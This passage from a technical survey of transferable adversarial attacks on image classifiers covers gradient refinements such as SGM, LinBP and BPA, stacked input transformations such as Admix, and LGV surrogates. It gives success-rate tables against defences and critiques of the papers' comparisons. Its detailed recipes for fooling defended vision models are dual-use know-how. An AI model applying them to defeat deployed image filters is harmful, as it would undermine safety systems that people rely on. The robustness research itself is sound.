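Wu and colleagues tested on images that the surrogates classified correctly, but they did not require the targets to classify them correctly too. Some of each score may therefore come from mistakes the target would make on the unmodified images. The target's error rate on those images can hardly be much above 7%, the score of the weakest attack, so most of SGM's effect is real.

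SGM alone roughly tripled the success rate of PGD from either single surrogate, but it remained well behind TI from ResNet-152. The published comparison for TI + SGM includes TI alone, the stronger component. Across all three targets, adding SGM to TI raised the success rate by 3 to 7 points with one surrogate and by 9 to 13 points with three. Adding surrogates helped TI much more than adding SGM did. Wu and colleagues remark that ResNet-152 was the better surrogate against hardened targets, whereas DenseNet-201 was better against undefended ones. Their figures show ResNet-152 ahead only for attacks that include TI, with DenseNet-201 still ahead for every other attack.

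### Linear backpropagation

SGM requires skip connections, so it cannot refine a network without them, such as VGG-19. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, started from a hypothesis by Goodfellow and colleagues that examples transfer because deep networks behave almost linearly. If that is right, a more linear surrogate should produce examples that transfer better. They took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and deleted every ReLU in its last two blocks. This raised the iterative attack's success rate against a Wide ResNet from 64.3% to 76.7%. But it also reduced the surrogate's accuracy, and the single-step attack's success rate fell from 39.5% to 28.7%. Retraining the altered network for a while raised the iterative attack's success rate to 91.4%, but further retraining lowered it, which the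 researchers attributed to overfitting.

LinBP, which ignores the later ReLUs only when it computes the gradient, reached 91.6% without retraining. In the backward pass, a ReLU normally multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose input was positive and a 0 for every other unit, and LinBP skips this multiplication for the later ReLUs.

In a ResNet this creates a new problem. If the module consists of weights Wᵢ, a ReLU and weights Wᵢ₊₁, the derivative of the block is 1 + WᵢMᵢWᵢ₊₁. In the later layers M is mostly zeros, so leaving it out makes the module's part much larger in comparison with the skip connection, the opposite of what SGM tries to achieve. Guo, Li and Chen therefore scale the module's part back to its former size:

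1 + αᵢWᵢWᵢ₊₁, with αᵢ = ‖WᵢMᵢWᵢ₊₁‖₂ / ‖WᵢWᵢ₊₁‖₂

If the module's derivative has a norm of 0.3 with the ReLU and 1.2 without it, then αᵢ is 0.25. This keeps the module's weight the same but changes the direction of its gradient. SGM instead keeps the direction and reduces the weight. The attacker can combine the two by multiplying αᵢ by SGM's decay factor.

The ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 300 steps, and 5,000 images that every undefended target classified correctly. The budgets were 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25.5, 12.8 and 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale used here. The table gives averages over five undefended targets. One competing method, the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), takes a finished adversarial example and pushes its internal features further in the direction they have already moved.

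| Attack on ResNet-50 | Budget 25.5 (%) | Budget 12.8 (%) | Budget 7.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 63.1 | 38.6 | 22.2 |
| PGD with randomness at every step | 77.4 | 50.0 | 29.8 |
| DI with momentum | 78.7 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
| SGM | 81.4 | 52.1 | 32.0 |
| ILA | 93.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 |
| LinBP | 96.9 | 75.5 | 46.2 |
| LinBP + SGM | 97.6 | 78.9 | 52.0 |
| LinBP + DI with momentum | 97.7 | 80.0 | 52.9 |
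| LinBP + randomness at every step | 97.5 | 82.3 | 55.9 |
| LinBP + ILA | 98.5 | 83.6 | 54.2 |

At the usual budget of 16, LinBP raised PGD's average success rate from 59.5% to 89.8%. Targeted attacks still rarely succeeded, with a rate of 6.7% with LinBP and 0.2% without it.

Guo, Li and Chen compared each combination only with its weaker component. They listed LinBP + DI next to DI, which made the gain at the middle budget look like 28 points. But LinBP alone had scored 75.5% in an earlier table, so DI and momentum together added 4 to 5 points. At the largest budget they added less than one point, because LinBP alone already succeeded on almost every image.

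The rows with added randomness suggest that the benefit of DI overlaps with that of simpler techniques. Without LinBP, DI and momentum beat the randomised PGD at every budget, but on a surrogate refined with LinBP, the randomised PGD does better at the two smaller budgets. Momentum may partly explain this reversal, since Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks can get worse after about ten steps, and these attacks ran for 300.

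Against an Inception network with ensemble adversarial training, LinBP had success rates of 76.1%, 31.3% and 14.3% at the three budgets, while ILA, the next best method, had 61.5%, 25.6% and 12.7%. Most of the examples fooled the network at a budget of 25.5, but that is well above the usual limit.

The other defended target was a ResNet trained on PGD examples. From the largest budget to the smallest, LinBP scored 48.6%, 39.9% and 37.1% against it, and ILA scored 42.3%, 37.8% and 36.6%. Guo, Li and Chen report these figures as victim error rates but don't give the model's clean error rate. More than tripling the budget added only 11.5 points to LinBP's score, which suggests that most of the total is errors the model already makes on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Naseer and colleagues cite had a clean error rate of 36%. If this model was similar, LinBP caused almost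 no new errors at the smallest budget and added perhaps 12 points at the largest.

### The Backward Propagation Attack

LinBP treats every unit the same, however far below zero its input was. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) wanted the gradient to depend on the size of that input. They also considered max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. Its derivative is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others, so a window of four discards three quarters of the gradient's entries. They hypothesised that both ReLU and max-pooling harm transfer by truncating the gradient in this way. *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had made a similar argument about ReLU for white-box attacks.

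Their preliminary tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, only partly support the hypothesis. Setting a random half of the gradient to zero between two stages of the network lowered success against a DenseNet only from 51.3% to 49.5%, and setting 90% to zero lowered it to 39.8%, so random truncation does fairly little harm. Changing half of the zeros in the ReLU derivative to ones raised success to 60.7%, and changing the rest added nothing. For max-pooling, changing 30% of the zeros gave 57.2%, but changing all of them gave 48.3%, which is worse than leaving the layer alone. Restoring some of the lost gradient therefore helps an attacker, but the amounts have to be chosen carefully.

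For ReLU, BPA borrows the derivative of a smooth function called SiLU:

σ(z) · (1 + z · (1 − σ(z))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

| Input z to the ReLU | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LinBP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BPA | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.09 |

Units near the threshold now pass on part of the gradient, while far from zero BPA behaves almost like the ordinary ReLU. For max-pooling, BPA divides the gradient among all the values in the window. The value zⱼ receives the share

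e^(t·zⱼ) / Σᵥ e^(t·v)

where the sum runs over every value v in the window. With t at 10, the setting for ResNet-50, a window holding 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 gives shares of about 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 and 0.0002. With t at 0 all four would be equal, and a very large t brings back the ordinary derivative. The shares always add up to 1, so the total gradient stays the same.

### BPA against defended targets

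Wang, Tong and He ran ten steps at a budget of 8, half the usual size. They tested nine networks on 5,000 images that all nine classified correctly, so the errors in the first four rows below include no mistakes on unperturbed images. The next five rows show results for separate defences. Every attack used momentum, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Target | MI-FGSM (%) | With SGM (%) | With LinBP (%) | With BPA (%) |
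|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, undefended | 51.5 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| Inception v3, undefended | 26.2 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained (three-model version) | 16.2 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 32.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 9.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| HGD | 16.6 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 34.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 8.0 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| JPEG compression | 16.7 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
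| Randomized smoothing | 13.0 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| NRP | 13.3 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 16.0 |

BPA roughly doubled the baseline's success rate against ensemble training, HGD, random resizing and JPEG compression, while SGM and LinBP gave much smaller gains. Still, about two thirds or more of BPA's examples failed against each defence, though more would presumably succeed at twice the perturbation budget.

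Scores against the NRP purifier ranged only from 11.0% to 16.0% across every attack and both surrogates in the study. Because such different attacks scored nearly the same, much of each score is probably the purifier's own error on clean images. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BPA improved on MI-FGSM by only 0.3 points against NRP, compared with 15 against HGD.

Testing the two repairs separately suggests that the max-pooling change helps more than the ReLU change against hardened targets. Against the undefended DenseNet, changing the ReLUs added 23 points to MI-FGSM and changing the max-pooling layer added 10. Against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, the ReLUs added only 1.9 points and the max-pooling layer added 5.7. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, and sharing out the gradient there spreads it over neighbouring positions, much as TI's blur does. TI was the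 most effective single technique against hardened targets in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The similarity may explain the result, although Wang, Tong and He did not test that.

Targeted attacks rarely succeeded against the three hardened networks. After 300 steps, BPA's highest success rate against any of them was 2.5%, compared with 23.8% against the undefended DenseNet.

### What BPA adds to other attacks

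Wang, Tong and He combined BPA with the earlier refinements and, like Guo, Li and Chen, printed only the weaker component beside each combination. Averaged over the nine networks with MI-FGSM, SGM alone scored 34.8%, LinBP 35.8% and BPA 47.0%. SGM + BPA reached 53.5%, which is 19 points more than SGM but 6.5 more than BPA. LinBP + BPA reached 50.0%, only 3 points above BPA. The smaller gain makes sense, since LinBP and BPA both alter the ReLU derivative while SGM changes something else. (The paper gives LinBP's improvement from BPA as 20.94 points, but its own table yields 14.2.)

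For input transformations, the published baseline was again the transformation without BPA. One of these, SSA, randomly alters the image's frequencies and averages the gradients from 20 altered copies at every step. SSA alone averaged 33.3%, and adding BPA raised this to 46.5%. But BPA with ordinary momentum reached 47.0% using one gradient per step. Once BPA had refined the surrogate, SSA's extra computation therefore gave no advantage over momentum. The two combinations were also nearly tied on the three ensemble-trained targets.

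The Scale Invariance Method (SIM), which averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image, did better on hardened target models. These figures compare SIM to BPA with momentum.

| Target | BPA (%) | SIM (%) | SIM + BPA (%) | SIM + BPA + SGM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, undefended | 80.5 | 70.1 | 80.1 | 88.0 |
| SENet, undefended | 54.3 | 39.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained (three-model version) | 32.1 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
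| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 17.5 | 15.2 | 26.1 | 30.7 |

Adding SIM to BPA changed the score by between −4 and +5 points on undefended targets, but raised it by 7 to 10 points on the three ensemble-trained targets. A study that tested only undefended networks would have concluded that SIM was useless on a refined surrogate. For the attack that combines all three techniques, Wang, Tong and He did report the score of the stronger component, SIM + BPA. Adding SGM raised that score by 5 to 13 points on the targets shown here.

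The results for BPA combined with DI and with TI are unusable. The appendix lists the same nine scores, to two decimal places, for both combinations and for BPA with a third transformation, so at least two of the three rows must be wrong.

The rankings also depend on how the researchers ran the older methods. Wang, Tong and He set SGM's decay factor to 0.5 on ResNet-50, although Wu and colleagues had used 0.2 for ResNets and gained 12 points from that choice on ResNet-152. BPA's measured lead over SGM is therefore probably too large. The number of steps may also matter. LinBP led SGM by 14 points in its developers' 300-step tests but by only 4 in Wang, Tong and He's ten-step PGD tests, which used the same surrogate, the same five undefended targets and nearly the same budget.

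BPA also depends on the surrogate having ReLU or max-pooling layers. Vision transformers generally have neither and need their own refinements. For convolutional networks, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* that these methods leave the convolutions unchanged, and proposed searching for a good backward path instead of fixing one by hand. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) correct the surrogate's forward pass as well as its backward pass in *Propagation rectified attack*.

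## Stacked input transformations and surrogates sampled from training: Admix and LGV

Input transformations change the image given to the surrogate, so an attacker can stack several of them without refining the surrogate. By 2021, researchers had built stacks that fooled most of the older defences, so a refined surrogate now has to improve on the whole stack, not just one part of it. LGV, which collects many surrogates from one training run, is a useful comparison because its developers claim that it beats combinations of older techniques by itself.

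### The four transformations

*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) tested four transformations, each with momentum. Two of them appeared in earlier sections as DI and TI, and are usually called DIM and TIM in stacks. Here DIM resizes and pads the image half of the time and otherwise passes it to the surrogate unaltered.

TIM blurs one gradient instead of averaging over shifted copies of the image. The shortcut works if a network responds to a shifted image almost as it does to the original, because the gradient for the shifted image is then nearly the original gradient, shifted:

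Σₛ wₛ ∇J(shiftₛ(x′)) ≈ W ∗ ∇J(x′)

The sum runs over the shifts s, wₛ is the weight of each shift, W is the grid of those weights (here a bell-shaped kernel 7 pixels square), and ∗ is convolution, which applies the blur. If the gradients along a row of pixels are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, and the kernel has the weights ¼, ½, ¼, every blurred value is 1. TIM therefore brightens every pixel, whereas the unblurred attack would brighten and darken alternate pixels. The blur makes the perturbation coarser and less dependent on exact positions.

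SIM, the scale-invariant method, changes brightness and not size, despite its name. It divides all the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the gradients from these five copies:

(1/5) Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x′/2ⁱ, y), for i = 0 to 4

Admix adds a little of another image before the same darkening. It draws three images from other classes and, for each of them (written x″), computes the gradient at

(x′ + 0.2 · x″) / 2ⁱ

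again for five values of i. If a pixel has the value 100 in the attacked image and 200 in the added one, the mixture has 140, and the five copies have 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. Three images at five brightness levels take 15 gradients per step. Without the added image, Admix is exactly SIM, so it replaces SIM in a stack.

Admix was inspired by mixup, a training technique that blends both images and labels, but it keeps the original label. When Wang, He and colleagues tried mixup itself, success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, and success on Inception v4 hardly changed (43.6% to 44.2%). They suggest that Admix works because the added image moves the input closer to a decision boundary, where the gradient points in a more useful direction. As evidence, they report that pasting in a patch of another image, which need not move the input closer to a boundary, transferred much less well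 than Admix. But pasting also covers part of the original picture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of moving closer to a boundary.

### What the transformations add to one another

The figures below come from attacks on Inception v3 with ten steps and a budget of 16, using 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception v4, undefended (%) | Inception v3, ensemble-trained (%) | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained (%) |
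|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| DIM | 1 | 64.3 | 19.9 | 9.3 |
| TIM | 1 | 48.8 | 24.8 | 13.2 |
| SIM | 5 | 69.4 | 32.5 | 17.3 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6 | 39.0 | 19.2 |
| SIM + DIM | 5 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 24.9 |
| SIM + TIM | 5 | 71.8 | 48.2 | 31.3 |
| SIM + TIM + DIM | 5 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Admix + TIM + DIM | 15 | 89.0 | 72.2 | 52.4 |

On the undefended network, the transformations' gains overlap. DIM, TIM and SIM separately add 20.7, 5.2 and 25.8 points to MI-FGSM, a total of 51.7, but together they add only 40. On the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, they separately add 3.1, 7.0 and 11.1 points, a total of 21.2, but together they add 40.3, nearly twice as much.

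Part of the difference is a ceiling effect on the easier target. The rest may arise because the success rate counts an image only once it crosses the target's decision boundary, and a hardened network keeps most images far from that boundary. One transformation may then move many images closer to the boundary, but it may take three together to push them across. A study that added each technique to MI-FGSM separately would therefore underestimate how much the technique contributes to a stack against hardened targets.

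The effect of TIM depends heavily on the target. Adding it to SIM + DIM loses 1.4 points on the undefended Inception v4 but gains 17 and 22 points on the two ensemble-trained networks. Similarly, adding SIM to the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) of the previous section helped only on hardened targets.

### Four surrogates against nine defences

For their hardest test, Wang, He and colleagues attacked four undefended networks at once: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 101-layer ResNet. They averaged the networks' raw outputs with equal weights and ran two stacks of input transformations on the averaged outputs. The older stack, SIM + TIM + DIM, was the strongest combination published before theirs. The new one replaced SIM with Admix.

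Four of the nine defences are filters in front of the ensemble-trained Inception v3. One is feature distillation, a version of JPEG compression redesigned to protect neural networks. The other five are complete systems from their developers: the top three entries in the 2017 contest, randomized smoothing, and a version of smoothing that adds adversarial training. The first row of the table is for the same Inception v3 without a filter and comes from a separate test of the same attacks.

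| Target | SIM + TIM + DIM (%) | Admix + TIM + DIM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained, no filter | 91.1 | 93.9 |
| The same network behind JPEG compression | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| The same network behind feature distillation | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| The same network behind bit-depth reduction | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| The same network behind the NRP purifier | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| HGD (first place in 2017) | 91.4 | 93.7 |
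| Random resizing and padding (second place) | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| Third-place entry | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Randomized smoothing | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 46.4 | 51.4 |

Across the nine defences, the older stack averaged a 79.9% success rate and the new one 83.3%. Admix gained 2.2 to 5.7 points on every defence, with the largest gains against the two smoothed classifiers. Errors on clean inputs inflate the raw rates, probably most for the smoothed classifiers, but they affect both stacks equally and so do not explain the gains.

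Some of the filters helped little compared with the first row. The network was slightly easier to fool with JPEG compression than without it. Feature distillation lowered the success rate by only two or three points, while bit-depth reduction and NRP lowered it by 13 to 15.

The extra surrogates contributed much more than Admix did. Against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, SIM + TIM + DIM had a success rate of 46.5% from Inception v3 alone, 72.3% from an undefended Inception-ResNet-v2, and 86.8% from all four surrogates. Replacing SIM with Admix raised the last figure to 90.0%. A weakness of the test is that the attacker had undefended models with the same architectures as several of the defences, which makes transfer easier, as the 72.3% figure shows. An attacker who has to guess the architecture should expect lower rates.

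### The cost of extra copies

The new stack computes 15 gradients per step on each surrogate and the older stack only five, so some of Admix's gain may come from the additional computation. Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, compared the transformations with five copies each. For Admix this meant five added images and no darkened copies. They crafted examples on Inception v4 and tested them on three ensemble-trained networks and eight other defences. The averages over the eleven targets, calculated from their figures, are:

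| Attack on Inception v4 | Average success rate on 11 defended targets (%) |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 20.4 |
| DIM | 34.3 |
| Random cropping | 34.7 |
| Admix without darkened copies | 37.6 |
| SIM | 46.6 |
| Admix, resizing, cropping and SIM together | 55.2 |

Without the darkened copies, Admix falls 9 points behind SIM, so much of the original Admix's success comes from SIM, which it includes. The stacked attack still beats its strongest component by 8.6 points, so stacking helps on defended targets even when every attack uses the same number of copies.

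The same researchers also measured the effect of extra copies on their own attack, which uses a trained network to choose a series of transformations for each image. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, raising the number of copies from five to fifteen increased the attack's average on the eleven defended targets from 61.0% to 71.3%. On the undefended Inception v4, the gain was less than 3 points. Admix's advantage of 3.4 points over the older stack, with the same threefold increase in gradients, is well within what more copies alone might achieve. Settling this would require running the older stack with three random resizings at each brightness level, a test that Wang, He and colleagues did not report.

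### How LGV collects its surrogates

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) varies the surrogate's weights instead. The name stands for "large geometric vicinity", meaning a wide region around the original weights. Gubri and colleagues first added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-50 at each attack step and found that the resulting adversarial examples transferred better. Adding noise directly to the image gradient did not help. The noise in the weights had to be the right size, so they looked for a more reliable way to find useful variants of the network.

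LGV starts from a fully trained network and continues training it with a high, constant learning rate. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Normal training lowers it in stages so that the weights settle, whereas LGV keeps it high enough for them to leave the point where they settled and move around the surrounding region. Gubri and colleagues report in the appendix that they train for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) at a rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of the original training. They save the weights four times per epoch, which yields 40 versions of the surrogate.

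The attack is the ordinary iterative one, except that each step uses a different version:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y; wⱼ))

Here wⱼ is the next set of weights in a shuffled list. When the list runs out, the attack returns to the start of the list. Each of the 50 steps takes one gradient, so crafting an image takes no more computation than attacking a single network. The attacker runs the ten epochs of training only once, compared with 130 epochs for the original network. The surrogates are slightly worse classifiers, with ImageNet accuracy falling from 76.1% for the original network to 70.8% for the 40 versions together.

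### Why flat regions of the loss might help

Gubri and colleagues' explanation depends on the shape of the training loss around a network's trained weights, where the loss is low. This region is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if it barely affects the loss. The standard measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. It averaged 558 for the original networks, 168 for individual LGV versions, and 30 for a single network made by averaging the weights of all 40 versions.

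An attack searches a different space, because it changes the image and looks for high loss. The researchers conjecture that the surrogate's loss and the target's loss have similar shapes over the space of images but are slightly out of line. Suppose that near its peak the surrogate's loss is

h − ½ · c · u²

where u is the distance from the peak along some direction and c is the curvature. The target has the same curve, shifted by a distance s. An attack that stops exactly at the surrogate's peak then reaches a loss of h − ½ · c · s² on the target. With s = 1, a sharp peak with c = 4 loses 2 units of loss, and a flat one with c = 0.5 loses only 0.25. A flat peak therefore tolerates the mismatch better.

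This argument holds only if flatness in weight space produces flatness in image space. To check this, Gubri and colleagues measured the loss on planes through the original image and two adversarial examples, one crafted with LGV and one on the original network. Averaged over 500 images, the LGV surrogate's loss was much smoother than the original network's, which had sharp peaks, and the LGV examples lay in a wide region of high loss. The target models' loss surfaces resembled the LGV surrogate's but were shifted, as the conjecture predicts.

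Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because the flattest surrogate, the network with averaged weights, did not transfer best. Against DenseNet-201, it scored 44.2%, while the 40 separate versions scored 69.3%. Adding random noise to the averaged weights raised the score only to 49.9%, so the particular directions in which training had moved the weights matter too. Some of these directions also help with other networks. Gubri and colleagues took the deviations LGV had found around one network and applied them to the averaged weights of another, trained independently. This beat random noise by 8.6 points on average but fell 7.5 points short of using the second network's own deviations.

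*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) gives more evidence for flatness. Stopping a surrogate's training early gave the same benefit whether the training data contained mostly robust features or mostly fragile ones, which counts against the usual explanation that networks learn their more fragile features late. In a run whose learning rate dropped at epoch 50, the best time to stop was between epochs 51 and 55, and sharpness fell at the same time. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a drop in the learning rate changes other things besides sharpness. Gubri and colleagues therefore also trained surrogates to minimise sharpness directly, and these transferred up to 47 points better than early-stopped ones.

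### LGV against other combinations, and combined with them

Gubri and colleagues compared LGV with momentum, DI, the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) and Ghost Networks, which randomly perturb the surrogate's internal layers. They used 2,000 images that all eight targets classified correctly, so the clean error rate is zero. The budget was 4, a quarter of the usual 16. The last column is the average over all eight targets, calculated from their figures.

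| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 (%) | DenseNet-201 (%) | Inception v1 (%) | Inception v3 (%) | Average of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 29.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| DI | 56.4 | 41.6 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| DI + momentum | 63.8 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 19.4 | 53.7 |
| DI + momentum + SGM | 66.9 | 50.9 | 42.1 | 23.6 | 57.4 |
| LGV | 85.5 | 69.3 | 58.1 | 25.3 | 70.9 |
| LGV + momentum | 88.7 | 73.2 | 60.7 | 27.4 | 74.0 |
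| LGV + DI | 84.4 | 74.9 | 71.5 | 38.9 | 75.7 |
| LGV + DI + momentum | 89.6 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 45.4 | 81.6 |

LGV alone beat every combination tested. On seven targets, it led the best rival by 12 to 19 points. On Inception v3, it led by less than 2 points, about the same as the variation between the three runs, so the result there is effectively a tie.

Of the four rivals that Gubri and colleagues call "test-time transformations", only DI transforms the input. They did not compare LGV with SIM, TIM or Admix, so their results do not show whether it beats the stacked transformations that Wang, He and colleagues had built. They also tested LGV only on undefended targets, eight in all.

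The combinations with DI and momentum are more informative, because the table includes LGV alone. DI and momentum together raised LGV's average by 10.7 points, and LGV raised theirs by 27.9, so each side contributed something the other lacked. (SGM, by contrast, lowered LGV's scores on the ResNets and the DenseNet by 8 to 11 points while raising them on the other three targets.)

The gain from DI depends on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. Against ResNet-152, DI added 27 points to the plain attack but subtracted 1 from LGV. Against Inception v3, it added 10 points to the plain attack and 14 to LGV. Varying the weights seems to cover the differences between networks of the same family, leaving DI little to add. A network of another design also processes scale and position differently, and LGV's 40 versions cannot reproduce this difference because they all share the ResNet-50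 design.

In the appendix, Gubri and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and the same pattern appeared. DI raised LGV's success rate against Inception v3 from 42.8% to 59.0% but lowered it slightly against ResNet-50. Momentum no longer helped, even with the plain attack.

Inception v3 is also the architecture of two of the three standard ensemble-trained targets. If the pattern carries over to hardened networks, LGV alone would be weak against them, and an attacker who uses it should add input transformations. This is a guess based on results from undefended targets. The direct evidence that transformations help a refined surrogate against hardened targets comes from tests of other refinements, SIM with BPA and TI with SGM, in the previous section.

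### Defended targets in 2025 and 2026

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) introduces LI-Boost and reports that it strengthens many kinds of attack, including input transformations and "model-related" attacks, which alter the surrogate. It also reports that LI-Boost works on defended models. The gains on model-related attacks come from adding LI-Boost to an already refined surrogate, so they don't show how much refinement improves an input transformation.

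Two other recent studies attack defended targets from ordinary surrogates, so their results show how much room a refinement would have to improve them. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA), which looks for flat regions in the space of images and leaves the weights unchanged. AFA combines two measures of flatness, how much the loss varies near the image and how steep it gets there, because each can miss a sharp spike in otherwise flat surroundings.

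At each step, AFA picks 20 points around the image and computes four gradients at or near each, 80 in all. It sums these gradients and adds a correction for flatness. At the published settings, the correction has a weight of about 0.003, compared with 1 for each gradient, so AFA comes close to averaging the 80 gradients.

These results compare AFA with two other attacks, GI-MI and PGN, using Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps. GI-MI is MI-FGSM with a better starting momentum. PGN penalises steep gradients and was the strongest competing attack on most targets.

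| Target | GI-MI (%) | PGN (%) | AFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | 66.4 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained | 22.2 | 64.4 | 73.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 9.8 | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| HGD | 4.3 | 39.0 | 43.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | 20.5 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| NRP | 57.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| JPEG compression | 48.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 56.0 | 83.5 | 89.8 |

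The high scores against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are probably weak evidence about hardened networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AFA reached 99.4% and 99.9% against these two filters, which suggests that they were protecting an undefended network similar to the surrogate. The NRP figures are also many times higher than those of Luo and colleagues. Results from different papers evidently can't be compared by the name of the defence alone.

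Most of AFA's success against hardened networks comes from averaging gradients over random samples. In an ablation, momentum with 20 random samples per step fooled the ensemble-trained Inception v3 on 62.1% of images. Adding the two-part flatness objective raised this to 70.5% but used four times as many gradients, and choosing more varied samples raised it to 71.1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report a result for plain sampling with 80 gradients, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the flatness objective rather than the extra gradients.

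The paper also combines AFA with DIM, TIM, SIM, Admix and the frequency transformation SSA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target, the transformations alone averaged below 35%, and adding AFA raised the average above 60%. The paper describes this as an increase of 20%, although the figures imply at least 25 points. AFA alone scored 44.7% on this target, making it the stronger component. The transformations therefore added about 15 points to an attack that already averaged 80 gradients per step, which is good evidence that they do more than stabilise the gradient.

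By 2026, input transformations had become much stronger. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) randomly stretches and shrinks strips of the image, then tilts the whole image as if seen from an angle, and averages the gradients from 21 such copies per step. From a single, unrefined Inception v3, again at a budget of 16, the attack scored 96.2% and 93.3% on the two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 and 89.7% on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The Admix stack had scored 72.2%, 71.1% and 52.4% from the same surrogate five years earlier, though on a different set of images and with 15 copies.

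At these rates, a refined surrogate could add at most 4 to 10 points on the three networks that most of this literature uses as hardened targets. Liu and colleagues also tested DiffPure and PGD-based adversarial training, which are stronger kinds of defence and so would leave more room for a refinement to show an effect.

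## A comparison of 23 attacks against nine defences

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks against nine defences, including DiffPure and PGD-based adversarial training. Five of the attacks were surrogate refinements. The papers that introduced the 23 attacks had compared at most 11. The figures below come from the revised study, which added two targets and appeared in a journal in 2026.

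### How the researchers set up the tests

Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, about five per class, that four ordinary convolutional networks all classified correctly. They crafted untargeted examples on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16. The 23 attacks were three momentum methods and five methods from each of four other families: input transformations, feature attacks, surrogate refinements and trained generators.

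The defences fall into three groups:

- Three filters: bit-depth reduction, random resizing and padding, and pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image.
- Three purifiers: HGD, NRP and DiffPure.
- Three adversarially trained classifiers. Two learned from PGD examples with a budget of 8, and one of these also has layers that denoise its internal features. The third learned from perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3.

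The researchers reduced each attack to its core technique. They ran the momentum methods for 10 steps, because more steps made them worse, and the other iterative attacks for 50. Every input transformation averaged gradients over five copies. Across five repeat runs on 1,000 images, the results had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, so few of the differences below are due to chance.

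### The refinements

Earlier sections described the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) and linear backpropagation (LinBP). The other three refinements change the surrogate more deeply.

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) replaces each ReLU with a Softplus curve, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). At the setting used here, β = 15, a unit 0.1 below the threshold passes on 18% of its gradient, and a unit 1 below passes on almost none. IAA also tunes the Softplus curves and the weights of the residual branches layer by layer, so that following the gradient moves an image away from the distribution of natural images.

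The Dark Surrogate Model (DSM) is a network trained from scratch on the output probabilities of an existing one. These soft labels show, for example, how much a picture of a dog resembles a wolf, which a single hard label does not. The training also uses mixed images, made here with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another.

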